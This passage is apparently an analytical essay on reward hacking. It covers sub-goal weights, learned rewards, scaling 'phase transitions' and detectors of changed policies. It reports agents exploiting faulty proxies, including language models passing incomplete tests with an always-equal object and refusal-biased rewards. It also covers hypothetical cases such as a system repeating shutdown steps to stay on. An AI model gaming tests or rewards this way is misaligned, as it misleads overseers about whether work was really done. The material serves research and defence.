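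Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except at the sub-goal, where it gives *M*/20, or 5 here. Staying at the sub-goal earns 5 per step under the proxy, while going round earns 105 every 52 steps, or 2.02 per step. Staying is therefore the best policy under the proxy, but it is the worst under the true reward. The final goal still gives twenty times as much per visit, but the agent can visit it only about once in 52 steps.

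For any proxy reward *b* at the sub-goal, staying wins when

*b* > (*b* + *M*)/(1/ε + 2), or equivalently *b* > *M*/(1/ε + 1).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the break-even value of the sub-goal's reward. A reward of *M*/20 exceeds this value only if the common state lasts more than 19 steps on average. In the version that Marklund and colleagues draw, the common state lasts 15 steps, so the break-even value is *M*/16.

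Conflation can produce an error of this size from a small β, because the sub-goal's value is much higher than its reward. With *M* = 100 and ε = 1/50, the sub-goal is worth 95.2 more than the common state, and the final goal is worth 98.1 more. A mixture with 5% value gives the sub-goal a proxy reward of 3.8 relative to the common state. Going round then earns 1.99 per step, so staying is again better.

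| *M* | Average steps in common state | Best true average | Break-even proxy reward at sub-goal | Break-even β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 12.6% |
| 100 | 50 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.2% |

(The break-even rewards in the fourth column assume that the proxy is correct in the other two states. The last column assumes conflation in all three.)

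The first theorem of Marklund and colleagues generalises this. For any positive degree of conflation, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1 if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof uses ε < β/3 and *M* > 9/β². For β = 5%, this means a common state that lasts more than 60 steps and a final goal worth more than 3,600. The table shows that much milder conditions can be enough.

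The theorem shows that for any given error, there is an environment in which that error is disastrous. No tolerance is therefore safe in every environment, but each environment has its own tolerance. For example, with *M* = 100 and ε = 1/50, a β of 2% does no harm because going round is still the best policy.

### Why the best policy changes so abruptly

Marklund and colleagues also explain the result with a diagram. They plot the long-run shares of time that each policy spends in the three states as a point in a triangle. Each corner of the triangle represents spending all the time in one state. The achievable points form a smaller triangle inside it, whose corners represent staying in the common state, staying at the sub-goal and going round.

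The smaller triangle is very flat. With ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on spends 15/17 of its time in the common state and only 1/17 at the final goal, which is the most time any policy can spend there.

A reward function corresponds to a direction in this diagram, and the best policy is the corner farthest in that direction. Because *M* is large, the true reward points almost straight up, towards the final goal, and the farthest corner is the one for going round. The edge from that corner to the sub-goal corner is nearly level, so the direction needs to tilt only slightly towards the sub-goal to pass the perpendicular to that edge. The sub-goal corner, at the opposite end of the triangle, then becomes the farthest. With *M* = 20 and ε = 1/15, a tilt of less than six degrees is enough.

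As the tilt increases, the true average stays at 1.12 up to the perpendicular and then drops straight to −1. A designer who tries slightly larger weights and sees no harm may therefore be just short of the break-even value.

### Which environments are sensitive

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
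- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The second property does not hold if the agent can reach each sub-goal only once. Zhai and colleagues used this one-way condition to prove that sub-goal rewards are safe.

Marklund and colleagues suggest an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder as a possible practical case. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A proxy learned from therapists' work might reward each short success. A cured patient stops coming, which ends the rewards, so the policy that scores best on the proxy could be to keep inducing one-minute successes and never cure anyone. Similarly, if the final goal is for a system to shut down, rewarding steps towards shutdown could favour staying on and repeating those steps.

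These cases are hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work. They also say that real proxies are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value, although they expect many to be influenced by expected future reward. The example doesn't show how common environments with both properties are, so it is best read as a warning about such environments.

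### Rewards learned from human choices

Engineers often learn a reward function from human choices instead of setting the weights by hand. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and a program fits a reward function to many such choices. The standard method assumes that the probability of choosing a clip depends on the total reward within it.

People may also consider where a clip leaves the agent. In a model from Marklund and Van Roy's earlier work, a person adds up the rewards in the clip plus the value of its last state. Suppose each choice is between two single steps from the same starting state. The starting state's reward cancels out, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states the agent reaches. The standard method treats this difference in value as a difference in reward.

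Marklund and colleagues prove in their second theorem that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if people choose in this way, there is unlimited data, and the comparisons link all the states. This is complete conflation, with β = 1.

Their third theorem applies this to the three-state example. The learned reward makes it optimal to stay at the sub-goal whenever

*M* > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²).

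The right-hand side is only 1.02 at ε = 1/50 and 2.33 at ε = 1/2. The environment no longer has to be extreme, because the error is the largest that conflation can produce.

For longer clips, Marklund and colleagues expect the method to learn some combination of reward and value, which they say leads to severe misalignment. The two theorems do not cover that case, and the outcome presumably depends on how much of the combination is value.

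The result also depends on what people have in mind when they choose. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues on the *advantage* of an action, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available in the same state. Using the exact advantage as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, but in Knox and colleagues' experiments, agents did poorly with rewards that only approximated it.

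### Montezuma's Revenge

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested reward learning on nine Atari games. They trained a neural network to predict reward from comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds, and trained an agent on the predicted reward without showing it the game's score. The agent also learned from expert demonstrations. A full run used 6,800 comparisons.

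One of the games was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, the learned reward function rewarded the agent for being at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. This case has both of the properties they describe, since completing the level ends the rewards, while the agent can stay on the top rung or return to it any number of times.

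The outcome fits their argument, but the cause was probably different. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it. In most of their experiments, and apparently in these, a program made the comparisons using the game's score. It does not anticipate future reward as a person might. Ibarz and colleagues instead attribute the loopholes to imprecise timing. Their reward models matched the score well over long stretches but less well over short ones, and in some games an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. If the reward for the key spread to the moments just before the agent got it, that would explain the agent on the ladder.

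Human comparisons provide better evidence of conflation. To encourage exploration, annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but this produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators gave hitting the ball priority over scoring points. This sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

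Comparisons also give little information about the sizes of rewards. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers and shoots enemies, the comparisons did not capture the extra value of bringing a full load of divers to the surface. The agent never learned to surface, although they attribute this mainly to the penalty for losing, which was too small to outweigh the benefit of extra time for shooting.

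When annotators kept making new comparisons throughout training, they could penalize each loophole as the agent began to use it. Scores sometimes dropped temporarily, but Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation.

### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

The three-state example shows that one kind of small error can be disastrous in one kind of environment. Skalse and colleagues' result from the first section is much broader. If agents may act at random, a proxy is *unhackable* (free of ranking errors) only if it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

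The proof is simplest for agents that can toss a coin at the start of a run and remember the result. Suppose the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither reward is constant. They then share a best policy and a worst policy. Let the agent follow the best policy with probability *p* and the worst one otherwise. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the agent's expected return rises steadily under both rewards.

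Any other policy must then have the same value as some mixture under the true reward and some mixture under the proxy. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, which is a ranking error. Such errors are avoided only if every policy has the same value as the same mixture under both rewards, and then both rewards order all policies the same way.

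In the delivery robot example with *c* = 1, the best policy delivers the parcel and a worst policy never leaves the depot. The loop in run B scores 2.22 under the proxy, the same as a mixture with *p* = 0.33, but it scores 0 under the true reward, the same as *p* = 0. The proxy therefore wrongly ranks the loop above any mixture with *p* between 0 and 0.33, including the earlier robot that delivers one time in five.

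Most reinforcement learning uses policies that depend only on the current state, so the agent cannot remember a coin toss. Mixing "always left" with "always right" by coin toss in a corridor means picking one direction and keeping to it, but an agent without memory would have to choose again at every step. For memoryless policies, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that the return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two such sums never conflict across a whole region of possible frequencies, they must rank all policies identically.

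The same argument applies to smaller sets of policies, provided they still contain a whole region. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result holds for policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy score. A designer therefore can't avoid the problem by ignoring policies that score badly on the proxy, even though training is unlikely to end with one. The result also holds for policies that act with only slight randomness.

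### Finite sets of policies

The result changes if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies on the list behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

The proof works by gradually changing the true reward until some pair of policies reverses in ranking. The pair must tie just before it reverses, and a tie is not a ranking error, so the designer can stop there. For the delivery robot's three runs, the tie occurs at the break-even value, *c* = 4.48. No weight from 0 to 4.48 reverses any pair of these runs.

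The cleaning robot from the same paper shows why randomness matters. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot cleans each room either always or never, there are eight possible policies, and the proxy never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two. But if the robot can act randomly, it could clean only the attic, and only half of the time. Always cleaning only the kitchen is better than this under the true reward, by 1 to 0.5, but worse under the proxy, by 0 to 0.5.

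Even without randomness, a proxy that also left out the bedroom would wrongly rank cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a designer can omit details if together they matter less than any single detail that remains.

Their result for random policies is very general, but it gives little information about the damage. A misranked pair need not lead to hacking, as in the delivery robot example at *c* = 1, and the loss may be small. The definition also counts a pair as an error even if training on the proxy would hardly ever discover the truly better policy. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that future definitions could ignore small losses in true reward, or account for how likely training is to reach each policy.

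### Other ways to measure a small error

An error can also be small because it affects very few outcomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models a designer who assigns each possible state of a finite world a value between 0 and 1, and a proxy that may be wrong about a limited share of those states. The paper calls a proxy catastrophic if pursuing it with ever greater power always drives the true value down to its minimum.

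If people consider no state perfect and do not value all states equally, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be harmful. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. One setting makes two trains crash and has a true value of 0. A proxy that is right about the other three settings but gives the crash a value of 1 will lead a powerful agent to cause it. One mistake would still be enough with ten switches and 1,024 settings. If some states are perfect, the proxy must be wrong about one more state than the number of perfect ones.

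Unlike a slightly wrong weight, this error affects only one state, but there it is as large as possible, since the proxy rates the worst outcome as the best. The theorem also shows only that such a proxy could pass the designer's test, not how often training would produce one.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead measures how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. It gives conditions under which a highly capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large number of bits. It also notes that most recorded reward hacking has been harmless and that designers could usually fix the objective.

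### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues object that unhackability is "clearly too restrictive" to be a useful standard, because hardly any real proxy could meet it. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it follows the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. They therefore require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under a baseline (the reference policy of the first section), and they judge hacking against that baseline.

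In one test, Laidlaw and colleagues simulated traffic with a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The true reward was lower total commuting time and the proxy was average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary driving. Cars trained on average speed alone blocked the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely.

The correlation broke down because the agent moved into situations that the baseline rarely visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage, in which *r* is the correlation and both improvements are relative to the baseline and measured in standard deviations:

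true improvement ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))

The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy differs from the baseline in how often it visits each state and takes each action there. It is zero if these frequencies are identical, and grows quickly when the agent spends time where the baseline rarely goes. The remedy is to subtract a penalty based on χ² from the proxy return during training. Language-model training already penalizes departures from a baseline, but the penalty is usually based on action probabilities, not the situations the agent ends up in.

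The three-state example shows why the penalty matters when *M* = 100, ε = 1/50 and the proxy gives 5 at the sub-goal. The baseline is an agent that moves or stays at random. Its average true reward is 0.95, and the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.996. The best policy for the proxy nevertheless earns a true reward of −1, so this is hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. With the penalty, using visits to states alone, the two policies are ranked correctly, as going round scores 0.09 standard deviations above the baseline and staying at the sub-goal scores 0.20 below it.

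Laidlaw and colleagues' own experiments also support the remedy, as these true returns from three of their simulations show:

| Simulation | Baseline | Trained on proxy alone | Trained with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Blood glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

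The penalty prevented the collapse in all three, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only a small part of the possible gain. The figures are for the penalty strength that worked best, and a designer could not identify that strength this way without knowing the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak in the worst case. They train the agent against the least favourable reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting penalty is similar but differs in strength, and their agents did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case. Their analysis also shows that the correlation places no restriction on the true reward in states the baseline never visits, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

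## Who finds and exploits a wrong weight

A wrong weight does no harm until the agent reaches the behaviour that the weight wrongly favours. An agent may get there because it becomes more capable, because its environment changes, or because an opponent leads it there.

### More capable agents

In the delivery robot example, greater capability can lower the true return. At *c* = 5, looping earns 11.10 under the proxy and delivering earns 10.40. A robot whose policy is too simple to include the loop will deliver parcels and earn a true return of 5.90. With the same reward function, a robot that can learn the loop earns 7% more under the proxy, but its true return falls to 0.

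Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, set out to study this effect systematically. They used four simulated environments:

- **Traffic:** the agent controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where a road narrows from four lanes to one.
- **Epidemic:** the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
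- **Blood glucose:** every five minutes, the agent chooses an insulin dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.
- **Riverraid:** the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies in an Atari game.

They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for these environments and sorted the faults into three types, one of which is misweighting. An *ontological* misspecification uses the wrong measure for the right concept, such as average speed in place of commute time. A *scope* misspecification measures over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

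Pan and colleagues then trained agents on each proxy with neural networks of different sizes. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
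| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Restricted scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalizes health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Counts smooth movement too little | Misweighting | No | No |
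| Riverraid | Rewards surviving without shooting, not points | Wrong measure | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost to the patient | Wrong measure | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. Pan and colleagues call these sudden drops *phase transitions*. Each marks a capability threshold, where a slightly larger network adopts a different kind of behaviour that sharply raises the proxy reward and sharply lowers the true reward.

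Capabilities other than network size also mattered. In the traffic simulation, agents that could set their acceleration more precisely earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In the epidemic simulation, the true reward fell slightly when more frequent testing gave the agent better information.

### The highway merge

The clearest threshold appeared in a task where cars merge from a ramp onto a highway and the reward uses average speed as a proxy for commute time. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slows highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks learned to stop the autonomous car on the ramp, as cars did in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic test.

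An example with invented numbers shows why stopping scores better. Suppose 19 cars on the highway drive at 28 metres per second if the last car doesn't merge, and all 20 drive at 25 if it does. Merging gives an average speed of 25, while stopping gives (19 × 28 + 0)/20 = 26.6. The stopped car counts as zero in the average however long it waits, but its commute time keeps growing. Over one kilometre, the other 19 drivers save a total of 81 seconds, so total commute time gets worse once the stopped car has lost more than that.

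The two rewards differ only in whether they measure speed or commute time, so the weights don't cause the problem here. Liu and colleagues, who reuse this simulation, list the same weights for both: 1 for speed or commute time, 1 for acceleration and 0.1 for the distance between cars.

The other cases were less dramatic. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions before infections were visible. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues counted such early restrictions as politically damaging. In the blood glucose case, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk by giving more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used ($1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin), extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,219 units, and it did not.

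The blood glucose case also shows that the experimenter decides which reward counts as true. Liu and colleagues use the same simulator with the roles reversed, making cost the proxy and health the true reward, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does the same.

### Whether misweighting is the milder fault

Only one of the four misweightings lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five other faults. This is weak evidence that wrong weights are fairly harmless. If the type of fault made no difference, a random split of the nine cases would still favour misweighting at least this strongly about one time in six.

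The count also depends on how one measures capability. In a separate test on Riverraid, Pan and colleagues kept the proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement and trained the agent for longer. The true reward rose with the proxy reward at first and then fell. This fault is listed as harmless in the table, which covers only the effect of network size.

The results for the highway merge are also inconsistent. For a later test, one author labelled 7 of 10 agents trained on a misweighted merge reward "problematic". That reward is presumably the one that penalizes acceleration too little, which the table also lists as harmless. The author judged the agents against one another, so an agent could be labelled problematic even if the true reward showed no downward trend with size. If both doubtful cases are counted as harmful, the share of misweighted rewards that cause harm rises from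 one in four to three in four.

The border between the types is not sharp either, because ignoring political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero. In Liu and colleagues' version of the epidemic simulation, the true reward gives political cost a weight of 10, the same as infections, and the proxy leaves it out. If that omission counts as a misweighting, two of the five misweighting cases are harmful, compared with three of the other four cases.

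Pan and colleagues tried only one wrong value for each misweighted term. The break-even condition implies that a wrong weight harms the best policy only if it crosses a threshold, and the harm can then be disastrous. The weights in the three harmless cases may not have crossed it.

At the other extreme, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training language models, argues that reward hacking comes from the structure of a reward that adds up separate components, and that changing the weights only "moves the exact hack around". This is too strong as a general rule, since lowering the checkpoint weight below 4.48 puts the delivery robot's three runs in the right order. The argument is more convincing when the agent can rarely achieve the final goal, because the agent can then still improve its score by collecting the other components, even if the final goal has a very large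 weight.

### Newer evidence on size

Most recent tests of the link between capability and reward hacking use language models, and they disagree.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) shows a threshold in model size above which models exploit a faulty reward much more often. The experiment rewarded models for writing programs that passed an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to any answer. At the end of training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the loopholes in 8% of its answers, compared with 48% at 7 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion.

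Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite trend. They trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones, but used a reward that scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. The hacking rate, as judged by a much larger model, fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. Even so, the training made 54.9% of the largest model's answers worse. The hacking rate also depended on the learning algorithm. Under an even worse reward, which gave credit for one exact refusal phrase and penalized everything else, the rate at 8 billion parameters was 45.5% with one algorithm and 67–68% with another.

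*SpecBench* (May 2026) reports that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their public and hidden test scores, but even the strongest had some gap. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak automatic grader. The larger models did better work according to stronger graders, but the share of the weak grader's newly credited points that the stronger graders rejected grew at a similar rate at all three sizes. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of size, because hacking rates depend heavily on the task and experimental set-up.

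These results are compatible if greater capability helps an agent both to do the task and to find exploits. An agent that can get high reward by doing the task has less to gain from an exploit. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested this by limiting how many correct solutions could count in each training step. Two small models first hacked, then solved problems legitimately for a while, then returned to hacking. Lowering the limit from 50 correct solutions to 10 made them return to hacking sooner. With easier problems and no limit, one of the two models never returned to it.

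Pan and colleagues' finding therefore shows that a more capable agent can do worse on the true reward, and that the change can be abrupt. However, larger models do not always hack the reward more.

### Detecting a change in behaviour

The drops were sudden, so a designer could not have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller agents. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed an *anomaly detection* task for policies. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not optimal. It must then classify another policy as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward.

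Their detectors follow the unknown policy through several runs. At regular intervals, they compare the probabilities the two policies give to each possible action, using either the Jensen–Shannon or the Hellinger distance, two standard measures of how far apart probability distributions are. The suspicion score is either the mean or the range of these distances over the run. The table shows how often a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

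| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, restricted scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, wrong measure | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing road, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong measure | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

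No detector was reliable on all five tasks. The two averages did best on misweighting, but the samples were tiny. The 81.0% on the highway merge, for example, is 17 correct pairs out of 21.

Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. On the misweighted merge, the best score for all three detectors was 0.824, the same as the score for flagging all ten policies.

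Distance from a trusted policy is an imperfect sign of harm, because a policy much better than the trusted one will also behave differently. Pan and colleagues add that a designer who uses a detector's score in training will need a detector that the agent cannot learn to fool.

The trusted policy supplies essential information from outside the training run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that a deterministic monitor cannot guarantee correct detection from the training record alone (the prompts, answers, rewards and model updates). Suppose a language model's answers all receive full reward. They might all be correct, or some might be wrong and the grader missed the errors. The record is identical in both cases, so the monitor makes the same decision in both and must be wrong in one.

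Beigi and colleagues supplied outside information in a different form. They collected programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the full ones. During training, they regularly asked the model three questions about each program: whether it solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. The share of programs for which the model gave clear answers to all three questions rose above 35% about 40 training steps before hacking became frequent. Some versions of the model scored high on these questions while hacking in fewer than 5% of their answers. Twenty steps later, their hacking rate averaged 37%.

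Pan and colleagues' claim that sudden drops come with little warning may therefore apply more to an agent's behaviour than to what a designer can find out by other means. But Beigi and colleagues' method requires the designer to already have the full tests, or at least know some of the loopholes. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before training starts, when detectable hacking will begin. Its predictions carried over to different model sizes, learning rates and orders of training questions, but the paper recommends the method for comparing the risks of training plans, not for making exact forecasts.

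### A changed environment

A safe weight can become unsafe even if nobody alters it, as the delivery robot's checkpoint weight of 4 did once the battery no longer ran out. Other changes ruin the agent's learning without affecting which policy is best.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studied such a change using small grid puzzles. In the main puzzle, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Metoyer added a reward for relieving three artificial needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time, and the reward on each step is the drop in the sum of their squares. This reward helped agents learn. In one setting, all 20 agents trained with it learned the puzzle, compared with 11 of 20 trained on the task reward alone.

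Metoyer then turned an unused action into a button that resets all three needs to zero. Across four settings, only 2 of 80 agents learned the puzzle when the button was available, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

The ranking cannot explain this failure. The level of need at the end of one step is the level at the start of the next, so the rewards for successive steps largely cancel out. However often it presses the button, an agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn no more over a whole episode than the starting level, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The trained agents earned about 0.7, but on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, a run that presses the button once or twice and then reaches the goal earns at least 1.46 after discounting.

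The agents also did not become devoted button-pressers. An agent that chose among its seven actions at random would press on 14% of steps. In two of the four settings the trained agents pressed less often than that (6% and 10%), and in the other two more often (19% and 27%). Their behaviour stayed close to random throughout. Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task, not that they learned to prefer the button. Charging for the button solved the problem in the setting where Metoyer tried it:

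| Cost per press | Agents that learned the puzzle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

For a simplified grid, Metoyer calculated that pressing stops being worthwhile at a penalty of about 0.011. Success jumps between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, which fits that figure, but Metoyer tested no values in between.

In versions without the button, some agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, including 18 of 20 at one growth rate. They resembled the boat that circled the lagoon, except that their loop did not earn them a good return. Picking up the key relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. In a group of such agents that Metoyer examined, the average discounted return was −0.94. Repetitive behaviour alone therefore does not prove that a weight is too high.

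In a follow-up study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) asked whether a reward chosen by automated search would resist the button better than one set by hand. The search tried 240 reward functions and selected for those that helped agents learn two puzzles. Each function had four needs, linked to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. The winning function also helped on a harder puzzle that was not used in the search. Agents trained with it solved that puzzle in 46% of episodes, averaged over training, compared with 0.4% for agents trained on the task reward alone.

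Metoyer then retrained agents on the key-and-door puzzle, with and without a free reset button. The average success rate over training was 83% without the button and 14% with it, and the number of agents that learned the puzzle fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents trained with no reward for needs had averaged 29%. Metoyer had preregistered a prediction that success would collapse, reasoning that the four needs start with a combined weighted level of 0.64, so pressing the button on the first step earns 0.64.

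Metoyer did not calculate the best policy for this second reward, but learning again appears to be at fault. All the weights are positive, so the needs can contribute at most 0.64 per episode. On the 200 layouts from the first study, the shortest route to the goal never took more than 26 steps. An agent that pressed the button once and then followed such a route would receive at least 1.37 after discounting.

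The search could not select against the button because no candidate ever encountered it. Metoyer advises designers to build the exploits they can anticipate into the environments they use for selection. The test covered one puzzle, one reward and a button that carried no penalty, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

### The price of a lure

An opponent can exploit sub-goal rewards by offering them at the wrong moment. For example, if a chess program earns reward for taking pieces, its opponent can sacrifice a pawn to draw the program's queen away from the attack.

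Suppose an agent expects a return of *V* from going on with its task. An opponent offers a bonus *b*, which the agent receives at once but which costs it *m* steps before it can continue. If it accepts, it earns *b* + γᵐ*V*. If it refuses, it earns *V*. Accepting is better when

*b* > (1 − γᵐ)*V*.

The right-hand side is the smallest bonus an opponent can use to cause *m* steps of delay. With *V* = 10, γ = 0.99 and *m* = 10, it is about 0.96, so the opponent can delay the task by ten steps with a bonus of less than a tenth of the task's value.

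| Delay in steps | Price at γ = 0.9 | Price at γ = 0.99 | Price at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 3.95 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 6.34 | 0.95 |

(All prices are for *V* = 10.)

Far-sighted agents are the easiest to delay, because postponing the goal reduces their return only slightly. If there is no discounting, deadline or per-step penalty, any positive bonus is enough to justify a delay of any length.

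If the opponent can repeat the offer, the agent may never finish. Accepting every time earns

*b* + γᵐ*b* + γ²ᵐ*b* + … = *b*/(1 − γᵐ),

which exceeds *V* under exactly the same condition as before. The lowest price of one delay is therefore also the price per round of an endless one. The delivery robot's checkpoint works in this way even without an opponent. After passing the checkpoint, the robot expects a return of 7.29 from going on to the door. At γ = 0.9, a two-step delay costs 0.19 × 7.29, or about 1.39. The robot receives its bonus one step late, on returning to the checkpoint, which raises the price to 1.54. This is the break-even value for a robot whose battery never runs out.

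These formulas assume that the agent loses only time. If the detour also has a probability *q* of ruining the task, the reward needed to lure the agent rises to (1 − (1 − *q*)γᵐ)*V*, which is about 2.76 for *q* = 0.2 and the numbers from the example. A trap that is certain to end the task requires the full *V*, here 10. Delaying the agent for ten steps without risking the task therefore takes about a tenth of the reward needed to stop it.

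A designer can use the same formula to check the reward weights. For each sub-goal that an opponent could supply, the designer estimates the delay and compares the sub-goal's reward with the return the agent would lose to that delay. *V* has to be the agent's own expected return under the proxy, including any later sub-goals, because the agent uses that return to decide whether to pursue the sub-goal.

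### Opponents in experiments

Very few experiments seem to test this danger directly. Several studies come close, but none traces an agent's weakness to the weights of a shaped reward.

The nearest theoretical work comes from computer security. *Optimal Decoy Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense in Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2023) models an attacker who moves through a network towards valuable targets. The defender can set up fake targets and choose how valuable each one looks, within a fixed total budget. The attacker can't tell fake targets from real ones and follows the plan with the highest expected discounted reward. The defender chooses values to make this plan end at a decoy as often as possible. Reaching a decoy ends the attack, so the decoy's discounted value must exceed the real target's, not just make up for a delay. If a real target worth 10 is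 eight steps away and a decoy is five steps away, the decoy must look worth more than 10γ³, or 9.70 at γ = 0.99. This is a formal model of baiting by reward, but the attacker is a planner with correct values for the real targets, not an agent that learned from badly weighted sub-goals.

*Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley, 2021) tested learning attackers in Microsoft's simulator of a computer network. The study added decoys and honeypots (fake machines that an attacker can break into) to the network. The attackers wasted more of their actions as the number of fake machines grew, especially when the fakes came early on the route. Taking over a real machine earned a reward of 1,000, while the first contact with a fake one brought a penalty of 100. The reward function therefore did not overvalue the fakes, and the attackers'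 inability to tell the machines apart better explains the wasted actions.

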